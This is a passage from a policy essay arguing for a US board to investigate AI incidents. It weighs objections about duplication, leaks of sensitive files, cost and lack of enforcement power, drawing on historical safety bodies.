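Opponents could argue that a new board would duplicate existing work. The task force, NIST, the NSA and CISA all have some part in handling AI incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would add auditors. Two presidents' administrations used this argument against the Chemical Safety Board. Duplication does burden companies, because engineers who spend a week answering five agencies can't spend it fixing the problem. But sending one report to every agency would remove most of that burden, and none of these bodies is separate from the people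 who give advice, use the models or approve the safeguards.

Leaks are a more serious worry. An AI investigator's files might contain working attack methods, stolen passwords and perhaps details of how to train a powerful model, which would make the agency an obvious target for foreign spies. It could reduce the danger by leaving the weights and most of the transcripts on the developer's premises and keeping only what it needed. Some senators seem prepared to accept a larger risk, since Warner's bill would give the NSA access to the weights of every new frontier model.

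A small board could investigate five or ten incidents a year, including near misses, and grow if it had to. Some might say there have been too few serious accidents to justify a permanent staff, and the known harm from the 2026 incidents was fairly limited. But every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a weakness in one is likely to be in all of them, as with the British army's aircraft in 1915. If even a small board seems too much, that is a decent argument for putting the work inside the NTSB.

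Many campaigners think binding rules are more urgent than an investigator. On 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate asking for enforceable government safety standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI (2026)). Senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill at the time (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The letter did not oppose an investigator, but its demands point to a weakness in having one alone, which is that it could not enforce its recommendations. If a board recommended that all developers isolate their test machines, careful companies would agree, but the others could ignore it unless a regulator made it compulsory.

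That is a good reason to want a regulator too, but not to delay the investigator until there is one. In 1882 Parliament provided for officials to investigate boiler explosions on land but still left inspection to voluntary associations. Rules written before anyone knows what causes the accidents can also be wrong, as the War Office's 1912 ban on monoplanes was. Until AI has a regulator, Congress could at least require developers to respond publicly to a board's recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them. Companies don't have to do this when they receive recommendations from the Chemical Safety Board.
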